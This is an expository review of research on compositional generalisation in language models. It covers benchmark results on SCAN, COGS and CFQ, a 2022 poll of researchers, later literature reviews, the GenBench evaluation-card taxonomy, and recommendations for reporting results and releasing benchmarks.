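Eight rules, each with one letter and four cells, give L = 8 × 5 = 40 and a score of 100. A list of the 16 examples gives L = 16 × 20 = 320 and a score of 0. The shortest program with a single wrong output gives L = 60 and a score of 93. Values of L below 40 count as 40, and values above 320 count as 320.

The results depended heavily on which cells a letter controlled. These are average scores over 30 datasets per column:

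| Model | Reasoning model? | A row | A 2 × 2 block | A column | Four random cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Yes | 96 | 57 | 27 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 93 | 43 | 30 | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 85 | 48 | 15 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 43 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four arrangements have equally simple rules, and the 16 examples are enough to work them out. Xu and colleagues suspect that rows are easiest because a row is a continuous piece of text. Even with rows, scores mostly fell when the first letter no longer controlled the first row, the second letter the second row, and so on. Gemini's score fell to 77 and DeepSeek-V3's to 13.

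A model can also score low while getting the outputs right. o3-mini's programs for random cells had almost no errors, but it scored 1 because they were long. The score measures whether a model finds the short description. When Xu and colleagues gave models eight of the examples and asked for the outputs of the others, Qwen-Max was right every time on rows, although its programs had scored only 47. The two tests also ranked the models differently. Xu and colleagues think finding rules and producing outputs may be different processes in a model. To check that weak programming wasn't the cause, they described the rules in English, and the four models they tried wrote correct programs at least 98% of the time. The conversion into a table relies on hand-made rules of thumb, which would be hard to extend to more complex tasks.

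### Training on parts and on wholes

The older benchmarks remain in use for pretrained models. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, from May 2026, compares two ways of training Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B further. In supervised training the model learns to imitate the correct output one token at a time. In reinforcement learning it produces eight answers to each question and learns to prefer those that get a higher reward. In the simplest version, only an exact match earns a reward. These are exact-match accuracies, averaged over three runs:

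| Split | Llama, supervised | Llama, with reinforcement | Qwen, supervised | Qwen, with reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 12% | 18% | 18% | 23% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69% | 72% | 78% | 79% |
| COGS | 81% | 84% | 82% | 83% |
| CFQ, MCD | 81% | 83% | 79% | 81% |

The best 2019 score on the MCD splits of CFQ was 19%, so most of the progress on these splits had come before any reinforcement learning. But CFQ has been public for years, so pretraining data may include it. The COGS scores look high, but a model could score 86% by solving only the lexical cases.

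Reinforcement learning mostly changed which answer the models gave first. On SCAN's length split, Llama trained with supervised learning got 11% of the commands right on its first attempt and 24% right at least once in ten attempts. After reinforcement learning with a more detailed reward, which also gave credit for the right actions and the right pattern, it got 24% right on its first attempt, and allowing ten attempts barely raised that figure. Testing a model on one answer per question can therefore miss commands it can solve.

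Tests of this kind are based on the assumption that a model that has learned the parts of a task should be able to do the whole task. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a model is trained only on the parts. In their simplest task, the model edits a list. A single step might insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might then delete the element at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. They trained small models on either single steps or combined tasks with five to ten elements or operations, and tested them on up to 30.

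Training on combined tasks also improved or preserved accuracy on single steps, while training on single steps helped little with combined tasks. The difference was largest when the model had to work out several branches and then merge their results. In that case, all the models were close to perfect on single steps, but the accuracy of those trained only on single steps soon fell to almost zero on the combined tasks.

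He and colleagues attribute this partly to the accumulation of errors. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get a chain of 30 steps right only 0.98³⁰ ≈ 55% of the time, even if it has no difficulty combining them. A tester who compares accuracy on a long task with accuracy on its parts should first calculate this expected loss. The researchers' other explanation is that intermediate results in a long task may look different from anything in the single-step training.

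### When software does the composing

Most people now use language models through a harness, software that passes text to the model, runs the code it writes and returns the results. Zhang and colleagues argue that the harness can supply the generalisation that the model lacks. An ordinary harness adds everything so far to the next prompt, so longer tasks produce longer, less familiar prompts. They favour a design called the Recursive Language Model, which keeps the long text outside the prompt. The model writes code that cuts the text into pieces and sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model. The task as a whole may then be new even though each copy gets a short, familiar one.

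A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters was trained on short versions of six tasks, with and without a harness, and tested on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With a recursive harness, which let the model run code and call copies of itself, scores on the long tasks closely followed scores on the short ones during training. Without a harness, the model often did better on the short tasks but improved less on the long ones. A simpler harness, which let the model run code but not call copies of itself, also worked well on tasks that a program could solve, such as following links through a large graph. It worked poorly on tasks that required reading and judging every piece of the input.

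The gains carried over less well to eight harder benchmarks. Training on the short tasks raised the average score of a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, in the recursive harness only from 46.1 to 48.5. Its score reached 58.5 after training on artificial tasks that another model, Claude Opus 5.5, had built to require the same strategies as the benchmarks. The larger improvement depends on knowing the kind of test in advance, so it is weaker evidence that a system can handle unanticipated tasks.

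Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the harness could combine its own skills. They picked 87 tasks that the trained system solved 97.5% of the time and chained them in groups of four, so that each correct answer unlocked the next task. If the tasks didn't interfere with one another, the system should have finished about 0.975⁴ ≈ 90% of the chains, or more because it had two attempts at each task, but it finished 55%. A hint to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the whole system lowered this to 47%, but training on examples of that strategy raised it to 78%. The system therefore had its own compositionality gap even though it could use code and helpers, and reducing that gap took training on how to combine the tasks.

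## What do surveys of the field and its researchers find?

Most researchers who study compositionality in neural networks agreed on a working definition of it in a poll by McCurdy and colleagues, but they divided almost evenly over whether existing tests could detect it. The poll ran in late 2022, before today's leading language models existed. Nobody seems to have repeated it, so the evidence on how opinions have changed comes from literature reviews and a later poll on a related subject.

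### The 2022 poll

McCurdy and colleagues tried to survey everyone publishing on compositionality in machine learning. They collected papers with "composition" or a related word in the title from an archive of language-processing research, papers from an earlier review of generalisation, and papers at major conferences that cite Lake and Baroni's work on SCAN. This gave them 246 papers, with email addresses for 574 authors. They added personal contacts and people respondents recommended, and invited 603 researchers. About 546 of the addresses worked, and 136 researchers opened the questionnaire. It was completed by 79, about 14% of those reached.

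Respondents rated 12 statements on a six-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and could add comments. The questions concerned Transformers close to the original design, and tasks in natural or formal languages, such as translation, arithmetic and SCAN, but not images. These are the results for ten of the statements, in shortened form:

| Statement | Result |
|---|---|
| The working definition of compositional behaviour is satisfactory | 81% agree |
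| Current models are compositional enough, and the topic needs no high priority | 88% disagree |
| Larger models and datasets will solve the problem | 81% disagree |
| Current methods for analysing a network's representations are sufficient | 82% disagree |
| Evaluation requires representations that people can interpret | 74% disagree |
| Evaluation requires parts that are tied to something in the outside world | 75% disagree |
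| Changes inside the model, or new architectures, will be necessary | 73% agree |
| Current behavioural tests are sufficient | 53% agree |
| Changes outside the model, such as to prompts or training data, will be enough | 43% agree |
| Explicit discrete symbols will be necessary | 40% agree |

McCurdy and colleagues define consensus as about 75% or more of respondents taking the same side, which happened for the first seven statements in the table. The table leaves out two statements about analyzing a network's processing, and neither reached consensus.

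The 88% figure needs careful interpretation because the statement combines two claims. Someone who thought models were already good enough but still wanted more research could also have disagreed with the statement.

The figures for remedies are also hard to interpret. The full statement about changes inside the model adds that changes outside it are unlikely to solve the problem, so nobody should agree with both remedies. Yet 73% agreed with changes inside the model and 43% with changes outside it, which adds up to 116%. One likely reason is that respondents who agreed with one remedy could skip the later statements. If the 73% leaves out people who had already chosen better prompts or data, it overstates the support for new architectures.

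### Agreement on a definition, disagreement on tests

Since 81% accepted the definition and 53% accepted current behavioural tests, at least 28% accepted the definition but not the tests. These positions are compatible because the definition covers every input whose parts a model handles correctly, while a test checks only a sample of inputs, and its designer chooses the parts, combinations and scoring rule.

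Even respondents who accepted the definition often found it too vague or informal for research. It relies on human judgement about what the parts of an input are, and people's judgements differ. Andrew Lampinen, one of the respondents, cited a 1971 finding that people's level of education affects how they interpret compound words. The definition also doesn't specify who decides whether an output is correct, and three respondents proposed rewordings to fix this. Other respondents objected that the meaning of a sentence often depends on more than its parts, so a model can divide an input correctly and still combine the parts wrongly.

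Several respondents, among them Ellie Pavlick, Jake Russin and Dieuwke Hupkes, objected that the definition counts memorised answers, which tell researchers little about how a model handles anything else. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, a 2025 survey by Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, argues that researchers can't determine systematicity under this definition because it doesn't require them to specify the parts or the contexts in which the parts appeared in training. McCurdy and colleagues had deliberately left learning out to avoid having to define generalisation. The 81% therefore agreed on a description of good behaviour, but not on a standard for testing it.

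Lampinen and Baroni called current behavioural methods "necessary, but not sufficient". Other respondents pointed out that success on one narrow task can't establish a general ability, and that artificial tasks may not predict behaviour on realistic ones. Many of the 53% who found behavioural tests sufficient made the same points, and some added that the tests work only if researchers control the training data carefully. The 53–47 split therefore partly reflects different views of how serious these problems are.

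Most respondents also saw no need to look inside the network (74% did not think interpretable representations were necessary). Many reasoned that the definition concerns only behaviour, so behavioural tests must be enough in principle, and that people's compositionality is also judged by behaviour. This view is consistent with thinking that current behavioural tests, such as SCAN and COGS, are not good enough. At least 21% of respondents must have held both views, since 47% found current tests insufficient.

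McCurdy and colleagues also sorted the respondents into six groups with similar answers. The largest group, 29% of respondents, mostly shared the majority's views. Another 18% thought that changes outside the model would be enough, and 15% were satisfied with all current methods of analysis. Another 15% wanted symbols built into the models and considered interpretable representations essential. Only 8%, about six people, were in the group most inclined to think that current models already compose well enough. In a separate analysis, respondents disagreed mainly about whether evaluation requires interpretability and whether current evaluation methods are adequate.

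### Who answered

The poll had only 79 respondents. Even if they had been a random sample, the margin of error on the 53% would be about 11 percentage points, too wide to show which side has the majority. They were not a random sample, and researchers with strong views may have been more likely to respond.

People who publish on compositionality also have a professional reason to consider it an open problem. McCurdy and colleagues partly address this concern by citing a broader poll of 327 researchers in language processing, 83% of whom rejected the idea that scaling up would solve practically any important problem in the field. But that claim is much stronger than the one about compositional behaviour, so it is easier to reject.

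The 36 respondents who agreed to be named include designers of SCAN and PCFG SET, and four of the poll's five authors. Those four make up only 5% of the sample, too few to change the large majorities, but they could affect a split as close as 53–47.

ChatGPT came out while the poll was open, and GPT-4 followed a few months later. In July and August 2023, McCurdy and colleagues wrote to the 65 respondents who had left an address and invited them to revise their answers. Of the 15 who replied, ten had not changed their minds and five revised some answers, including two whose changes moved them to a different group. McCurdy and colleagues take this as evidence that the original results were still representative, but the evidence is weak because 50 of the 65 did not reply.

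### Two literature reviews from 2024

Russin and colleagues reviewed the evidence for readers in philosophy, cognitive science and neuroscience. They concluded that ordinary recurrent, convolutional and Transformer networks all perform worse on compositional splits than on random ones. They also concluded that three approaches can narrow this gap: architectures with a built-in preference for compositional solutions, meta-learning, and pretraining on large amounts of text. Designers have found it hard to scale up the special architectures to tasks like general language modelling, where large, ordinary Transformers dominate.

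Their evidence on pretraining includes a test of a GPT-3 model on a compositional split of SCAN, where it got 16.7% right with an ordinary prompt and 99.7% with a prompting method that works up from simple cases to hard ones. On SCAN, at least, this supports the 43% of respondents who expected changes outside the model to be enough. Critics might call an ability fragile if it appears only with the right prompt, but Russin and colleagues reply that people's performance also depends on the instructions they get.

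The review also explains why researchers can disagree about whether such a success counts as new. A combination may be unlike the other examples in the prompt but still be a kind of problem the model met in pretraining, so one can argue that the model never went beyond its training. Russin and colleagues suggest that the same may be true of people, who perhaps generalise to new combinations only in areas for which evolution or experience has prepared them.

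Russin and colleagues accept behavioural tests as evidence of compositional generalisation and want evidence from inside a network only to determine whether it implements a traditional symbol system. They warn against defining a symbol system as any system that behaves compositionally, because the term would then no longer explain the behaviour.

Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi reviewed the field from a computer science perspective in *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models*. They classify 12 datasets by the five senses of compositionality that Hupkes and colleagues tested on PCFG SET. Eleven of the datasets test systematicity and seven test productivity, but only PCFG SET tests the other three: substitutivity, localism and overgeneralisation. The classification slightly understates the coverage because it omits the translation tests of Dankers and colleagues, which include one on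 synonyms and one on idioms.

CFQ is the exception on systematicity, because Sinha and colleagues list it as a test of productivity alone. This is surprising, since Keysers and colleagues built CFQ to test new combinations of familiar parts, and Sinha and colleagues treat the method behind it as a form of systematicity testing elsewhere in their review. Researchers can disagree about which sense of compositionality a dataset measures, even when they agree on the five senses.

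Sinha and colleagues describe both the theoretical and experimental evidence on Transformers as contradictory. Two proofs conflict because their assumptions differ. One shows that a simplified Transformer, whose attention picks out single positions, ignores most of its input and can't determine whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The other shows that Transformers can in principle carry out any computation, assuming the network has access to all the information in the input.

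Surveys also report a dispute over whether large models suddenly acquire abilities that smaller ones lack. One explanation is that the jumps come from the scoring. If an answer has ten symbols and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others, its exact-match accuracy is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%. At 95% per symbol, it is about 60%. Most compositionality benchmarks use exact match, so a moderate improvement per symbol can look like a new ability.

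The review's main criticisms of current evaluation are that most controlled tests use artificial data, that the training data of large models may contain the test items, and that theorists have no standard method. Sinha and colleagues conclude that a language model's better score on a compositional task doesn't necessarily mean it generalises better.

### How demanding the benchmarks are

The 2025 survey by Vegner and colleagues takes up a question that the five senses leave open: how much a test demands within the category of systematicity. They use three levels that the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley proposed in 1994:

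- Weak systematicity is handling new combinations of words when each word keeps a grammatical position it had in training. A learner who has seen "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" can handle "Mary loves John".
- Quasi-systematicity extends this to sentences with clauses inside them, as long as each word still has a familiar position.
- Strong systematicity is handling words in positions where they never occurred in training, including inside embedded clauses.

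They assign the best-known tests to these levels, with some hedging:

| Test | Level it requires |
|---|---|
| SCAN, random split | Probably weak |
| PCFG SET, systematicity | Apparently weak |
| SCAN, length | At least quasi |
| PCFG SET, productivity | At least quasi, with some strong cases |
| SCAN, "jump" | Strong, but without embedded clauses |
| COGS, generalisation set | Strong |

By this classification, a network can pass the "systematicity" test of PCFG SET without the ability that COGS requires. Vegner and colleagues conclude that many benchmarks test only the lower levels and that new ones should aim for the strong level. They add that researchers may be able to claim strong systematicity only for models they train themselves, because pretraining data are so hard to check.

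### Opinions since 2023

The closest later poll, reported in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), covered intelligence rather than compositionality. It collected answers from 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025. The questionnaire described generalisation as handling new types of data and situations. About 86% of respondents considered it relevant to intelligence, 54% thought that current systems based on language models lacked it, and 29% agreed that such systems were intelligent. The 54% is well below the 88% who found compositional behaviour inadequate in 2022, but this doesn't show that opinions changed, because the polls differed in their questions and respondents. Højer and colleagues also suspect that researchers hesitate to state definitively what current systems can't do.

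Recent reviews disagree more openly than those of 2024. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that networks match people on compositionality when both face the same empirical standards. They still see a gap but call it "smaller than ever before". Some of their evidence is anecdotal, such as a model's ability to write a proof in Shakespearean verse. They also cite a finding that about 67% of sentences written by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data.

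Four of the five researchers who wrote this review are among the named respondents to the 2022 poll, so the review isn't an independent check on the poll. Like the review by Russin and colleagues, it relies on Lake and Baroni's meta-learning network as evidence of human-like composition. Both reviews came before the 2026 experiments in which that network failed on slightly altered rules and longer chains, so this part of their case is now weaker.

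Other researchers reject the optimistic view. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) is subtitled "Still No Human-like Systematic Compositionality in Neural Networks", and Goodale and Mascarenhas concluded in 2026 that Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 challenge "remains unmet".

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) may challenge the view of the 40% who thought explicit symbols necessary. It reports that networks can develop symbolic structure through learning, without having symbols built in. A network might therefore get the benefits of symbols without an explicit symbolic component. But the networks may deviate from exact symbol structures, and the paper leaves open whether these deviations are noise or help the networks combine strict rules with statistical knowledge.

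Researchers on both sides want better tests. Griffiths and colleagues call for tasks that differ enough from language models' training data and are fair to both people and machines. Besides accuracy, they recommend comparing errors, response times or uncertainty, and the ability to explain an answer. Willkomm and colleagues, who are much more sceptical about what networks have learned, want tests that distinguish systematicity, productivity and inferential coherence, which is the ability to draw logically similar inferences consistently. They argue that designing such tests deserves at least as much attention as designing new architectures, training sets and benchmarks.

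## What should be reported and shared?

Researchers who disagree about what neural networks have learned agree that the tests should be improved. One improvement is to report existing tests more fully. For example, Csordás and colleagues could trace part of a low COGS score to early stopping because Kim and Linzen's code was public. When a paper omits a training setting like this and its code is private, readers can't tell whether a low score comes from the network, the split or the training procedure.

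### The GenBench taxonomy

Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, proposed a common way to describe tests of generalisation in natural language processing (NLP). Hupkes had also led the work on PCFG SET. In their project, called GenBench, researchers classify each experiment on five axes:

- Motivation is the reason for the test. Researchers may want to know where a model is usable (practical), whether it generalises as people do (cognitive), whether it has learned the task as intended (intrinsic), or whether it works equally well for different groups of people (fairness).
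- Type is the kind of generalisation: compositional, structural, robustness to accidental patterns in the training data, or generalisation across tasks, languages or domains (kinds of text).
- Shift type is the way in which the test data differ from the training data.
- Shift source is the origin of that difference. The data may come from two existing collections, from one collection that researchers split on purpose, from a natural collection paired with a generated one, or entirely from a generator.
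- Shift locus is the pair of stages between which the data change, such as training and testing, or pretraining and testing.

On this card, "structural" refers to whether a model handles grammatical forms correctly, regardless of what the forms mean. The structural cases of COGS belong under "compositional" instead, because the network has to produce a meaning.

The shift types have a statistical definition. If x is an input and y its correct output, then

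p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

In a covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes but p(y|x), which describes the task, stays the same. In a label shift, the same inputs get different outputs. For instance, "It doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. In a full shift, both p(x) and p(y|x) change. Hupkes and colleagues add assumed shift, for experiments in which researchers claim that training and test data differ but have not checked.

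Researchers mark their entries on an evaluation card, a small grid that they can print in the paper. The idea follows model cards and datasheets, which are standard descriptions of models and datasets. Here is a card for the "jump" split of SCAN as Lake and Baroni first used it:

| Axis | Options on the card | SCAN, "jump" |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Practical, cognitive, intrinsic, fairness | Cognitive |
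| Type | Compositional, structural, task, language, domain, robustness | Compositional |
| Shift type | Covariate, label, full, assumed | Covariate |
| Shift source | Naturally occurring, partitioned natural data, generated shift, fully generated | Fully generated |
| Shift locus | Train–test, finetune train–test, pretrain–train, pretrain–test | Train–test |

Hupkes and colleagues cite SCAN as an example of compositional generalisation and of fully generated data. The shift is covariate because commands like "jump twice" are missing from training while the rules for translating commands stay the same. The locus is train–test because the networks had no pretraining.

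GenBench allows only one motivation per experiment, and the choice here is a matter of judgement. The motivation could also be classed as intrinsic, since the experiment tests whether a network has learned the rules of the task. "Cognitive" fits slightly better because systematicity, which appears in the paper's title, is Fodor and Pylyshyn's term for a property of human thought.

The card depends on the experiment as well as the dataset. Furrer and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained T5 on the same split, so their card would list "finetune train–test" as the locus and also need an entry for the difference between T5's pretraining text and SCAN.

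The card omits something important for predicting results, because exactly the same entries describe the "turn left" split, on which Lake and Baroni's overall-best network did far better. Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge that the taxonomy doesn't capture how far apart two distributions are, although this distance may strongly affect difficulty. They also say that it provides no standard data or testing procedures.

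### What the review found

Hupkes and colleagues used the taxonomy to classify 619 experiments from 449 papers. They searched an archive of language-processing research for papers with a form of "generalise" or "generalisation" in the title or abstract. One person labelled each paper, a second checked the labels, and a third settled disagreements. *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP*, the 2023 journal version, covers more than 700 experiments.

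Generalisation across domains was the most common type in the studies Hupkes and colleagues reviewed, at over 30%. Only 11% of all the studies used fully generated data, but most studies of compositional generalisation did, and their most common motivation was practical. Hupkes and colleagues consider this a mismatch, since they know of little evidence that compositional models do better on natural language tasks. More than a fifth of all practically motivated studies used generated data or artificial splits, so researchers who want to improve real systems may be running tests that reveal little about those systems. Chaabouni and colleagues' work on SCAN and translation is an example of the comparison needed, but Hupkes and colleagues knew of very few others.

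They also found that assumed shifts had become more common over the previous five years. They attribute this to the growth of large pretraining collections, which are hard to analyse and often not public.

The review's keyword search would miss a paper that tests composition without using the word "generalisation". The review also leaves out tests that involve images and studies of networks' internal representations.

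### The collaborative task and the use of the cards

Hupkes and colleagues wanted researchers to build and host tests together, so GenBench ran two workshops with an open call for benchmarks. The proceedings of the first, GenBench (2023), contain seven full papers submitted to this call and 11 other papers. In one of the seven, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo applied the divergence measures of Keysers and colleagues to machine translation.

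For the second workshop, GenBench narrowed the task to large language models. Participants had to make a new version of a popular test set (of exam questions, programming problems or questions about social situations) that differed more from one of three public pretraining collections, which they could search with a program. Each new test set needed at least 200 examples. Participants submitted their data through a public code repository, along with a paper that had to include an evaluation card. Reviewers judged the paper, and the organisers added the accepted tasks to the repository. According to the proceedings, GenBench (2024), the workshop's task produced only two full papers.

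It is hard to tell how widely researchers have used the cards, because nobody seems to have published a count of papers that include one. Indirect evidence suggests limited use. In September 2025, the newest item in the GenBench website's news list was from July 2024, and GenBench had archived the repository of the 2023 task. In April 2026, the archive page for *The workshop on generalisation (benchmarking) in NLP (GenBench)* listed proceedings only for 2023 and 2024. The end of the workshops doesn't prove that the cards have fallen out of use, because researchers can still make one for any paper with the website's tool.

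### A reporting list

A GenBench card describes what kind of test researchers ran, but readers need more information to interpret the score. Each item below has changed, or could easily change, a conclusion about compositional generalisation.

- The definition of composition. Researchers should name the sense they test, such as systematicity or productivity, and list the parts and the rules that combine them. They should also state what doesn't count. *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, gives the example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. The same exclusion would have met several objections to the working definition in the 2022 poll.
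- The split and its measured properties. These include the method, the sizes of the two sets, the longest output in each, and the atom and compound divergence. Depending on the task, researchers should add the similarity index or the share of test items that are equivalent to a training item. From a high atom divergence, like that of SCAN's "jump" split, a reader can see that more than the combinations has changed.
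- The number of seeds and the spread of scores. Chance in the training run can matter far more than chance in the choice of test items. COGS has 21,000 generalisation items, so for a score of 35% the standard error from the choice of items is about √(0.35 × 0.65 / 21,000), or 0.3 points. Kim and Linzen's runs differed by a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points. An error bar based on the items alone would make the score look about twenty times as stable as it is.
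- The validation method. Researchers should state which examples they used to choose the settings and to decide when to stop training. Random validation examples can end training too early, and examples from the test distribution can make scores too high.
- The normalisation of outputs. Harmless differences, such as extra spaces, can turn right answers into wrong ones, as they did for T5 on COGS. A paper should state the exact rule and, if possible, the score before and after.
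- Results by type of item. A high average on COGS can conceal a complete failure on its structural cases.
- Simple baselines. One is a model that doesn't see part of the input, such as the image. Another is the same model's score on the parts alone. If a task requires a strict output format, *Measuring what Matters* recommends testing the format separately and allowing retries, so that a formatting error doesn't count as a failure of the ability under test.
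- Human scores. Without them, readers may compare a network with a perfect score that people don't reach either. A paper should also state how many participants the researchers excluded and why, since results from successful learners alone, as in Kim and Smolensky's study, may not hold for everyone.
- Exposure in pretraining. Researchers should name the pretraining data and state whether they searched them for the test combinations. If they couldn't, they should say so. If they replaced familiar words with invented ones, they should also report scores for those words in familiar positions, since the model may simply have trouble with odd strings.

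Lake and Baroni's original experiments on SCAN meet many of these requirements, but they did not include human scores. They also had no numerical measure of how far the training and test sets differed, because Keysers and colleagues published their measure a year later.

*Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 benchmark articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 78% define what they measure, but almost half of the definitions are contested. Only 16% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 32% compare models with people. These figures are approximate, because two reviewers who independently coded a sample of 46 articles agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also excludes many benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

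Uncertainty estimates matter more when test sets are small. In 2024, GenBench set its minimum at 200 examples. On a test set of that size, a score of 50% has a standard error of 3.5 points, so a five-point lead over another model could easily be due to chance.

### Shared formats for results

Reports also need a common format so that others can combine them. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) introduces a shared format and a public repository for evaluation results. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *What Evaluation Cards is built on*, the repository collects scores from papers, leaderboards and developers' descriptions of their models, and records the model, benchmark, metric, value and source for each score. A companion format covers the benchmark itself, including its splits, intended use and known limitations.

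*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer on top of these collections to help readers interpret the scores. Its cards share a name with GenBench's but describe reported results rather than the design of a generalisation test. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* treats a published score as a claim and an empty field as a claim that nobody has made.

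The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* examines a collection of more than 134,000 reported scores and finds that 78% of results lack at least one setup detail needed to rerun the test. The most common omissions are the limit on output length (77%) and the decoding settings, which control how a model picks each next word (76%). Both can change a model's score on a compositionality test.

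A shared format makes scores comparable only if it records what made them differ. Unless the metric's entry describes the normalisation rule, a repository could accurately list T5's COGS score as either 82.9% or 0%.

### What to release

A full release would have five parts, and each allows a check that the others don't.

Researchers can use the data generator to change the test, as Moisio and colleagues did when they regenerated COGS with a broader grammar. A fixed list of sentences isn't enough for such an experiment.

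Sharing the exact splits matters because one recipe can produce many different splits. Two groups that followed the same recipe for a maximum compound divergence split could get different scores from identical networks.

The code contains choices that authors may not realise are important, such as the default settings of a programming library.

Sharing model outputs lets others rescore a test without running the model again and look for patterns in the errors. For example, the release of *BenchBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems write benchmarks, includes the generated questions, every response, the answer extracted from each response, the scoring method, and flags for questions of doubtful quality. A reader who disagrees with the extraction or the flags can recalculate the scores.

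A version history prevents confusion between datasets with the same name, such as the versions of COGS with and without variables. The score table in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), for instance, has a version number and a date.

### Public release and clean test items

Publishing a test lets other researchers check it, but also makes it harder to keep out of training data. Developers collect pretraining text from the web on a very large scale. The CONDA workshop notes, in its call for reports of contaminated data, that this makes it difficult to exclude test items or even to detect them afterwards.

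One compromise is to publish the inputs and keep the answers private. Kush Dubey (GenBench, 2024) tested whether inputs alone inflate scores. Dubey gave language models extra pretraining on either unlabelled texts from the test set or similar texts from outside it, then trained them on 50 or 100 labelled examples. Across 25 text classification tasks and three models, Dubey found no evidence that the test texts gave an unfair advantage.

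This result is reassuring for classification but less so for composition, where researchers want to withhold the test inputs as well as the answers. A network given the command "jump twice", even without its translation, has evidence that "jump" combines with "twice" as "walk" does. The SCAN "jump" split withholds exactly this evidence. Anyone who knows the rules of a small artificial language can also work out the private answers.

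*Measuring what Matters* recommends keeping some items private for later checks and including tests for contamination in the benchmark itself. It also suggests adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can search for to find and remove copies of the test, though this works only if they look for it. The review also mentions procedurally generated tasks, for which a program can produce new items.

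Artificial benchmarks are easy to renew if the generator can produce enough new items. SCAN has only 20,910 commands, so anyone with its public grammar can generate the whole test. A version with unseen items would need new words or new rules. For a larger grammar, a reasonable arrangement is to release the generator and one complete set of splits, keep a second set private for a limited period, and publish it with all model outputs when a third replaces it. Other researchers can then check every old result, although they have to trust the organisers about the current one.

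### Objections to common standards

A standard may fix one definition of a disputed concept. Compositionality is at risk of this because the tests on PCFG SET alone cover at least five senses of the term, while the GenBench card has a single box for all of them. Hupkes and colleagues reply that the taxonomy can gain new values and axes, and that evaluation has to change as models do. They want a broad community to control a shared platform, so that no single group decides which tests matter.

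The history of GenBench partly supports the objection. A platform can evolve only if people maintain it. GenBench's organisers did change the task between 2023 and 2024, but the new version covered only three existing test sets for large language models, none designed to test composition, and it attracted fewer papers.

This problem affects the reporting list less than a standard set of tests, because researchers can choose their own definition as long as they state it. Those who think the structural cases in COGS are unfair can use the same list as those who consider them essential, and both can draw their own conclusions from the scores by item type.

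Another objection is that researchers will tune their systems to any test that becomes standard. *Measuring what Matters* describes how this can happen without cheating. If a community keeps only the methods that raise scores on a popular benchmark, those methods become specialised to it, as if everyone had used the test for validation. This has probably happened with SCAN already, since the stack machine of Chen and colleagues solved all of SCAN's splits but failed on PCFG SET. New SCAN commands would not have exposed the problem, because they would follow the same rules, which the machine's operations already fit. Only a different task could expose it, so a standard should include results on several tasks with different kinds of rules.

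The most practical objection is the amount of computing required. The experiments in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), which tested language models of several sizes on a range of datasets, took 5,500 hours on specialised processors. This would take about 230 days on a single processor, and the largest models needed several at once. A standard that required this much computing would exclude many university groups.

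*Measuring what Matters* recommends that researchers publish its checklist as an appendix and explain each item they skipped, since not every benchmark is expected to satisfy every item. It also argues that a small benchmark with well-chosen test items can be more valid than a large one, and cheaper to run. Some of the documentation can be automated. For *BenchmarkCards* (2024), researchers had a language model fill in a standard description from a benchmark's paper and write "N/A" wherever the paper gave no information. This saves time but can't recover details missing from the paper.

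Another way to save money is to run a few benchmarks and predict the scores on the others. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* treats the table of scores by model and benchmark as low-rank, which means that a few numbers for each model and each benchmark are enough to reconstruct most of the scores. Prediction is risky for compositional generalisation because the method relies on regular patterns across benchmarks, and rankings on compositional tests agreed poorly in 2023. A predicted score could therefore miss the differences that the tests are meant to find.

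Most items on the reporting list take little extra work. Researchers already know their definition, validation method and normalisation rule, and they can compute results by item type from outputs they already have. Extra seeds take little compute for small networks trained from scratch, which account for much of the research on SCAN and COGS, but a lot for large models. Human experiments are expensive, though Lake and Baroni's comparison needed only 25 participants. A group without the resources for extra seeds or human experiments can report one run and no human score, and state that it did so.
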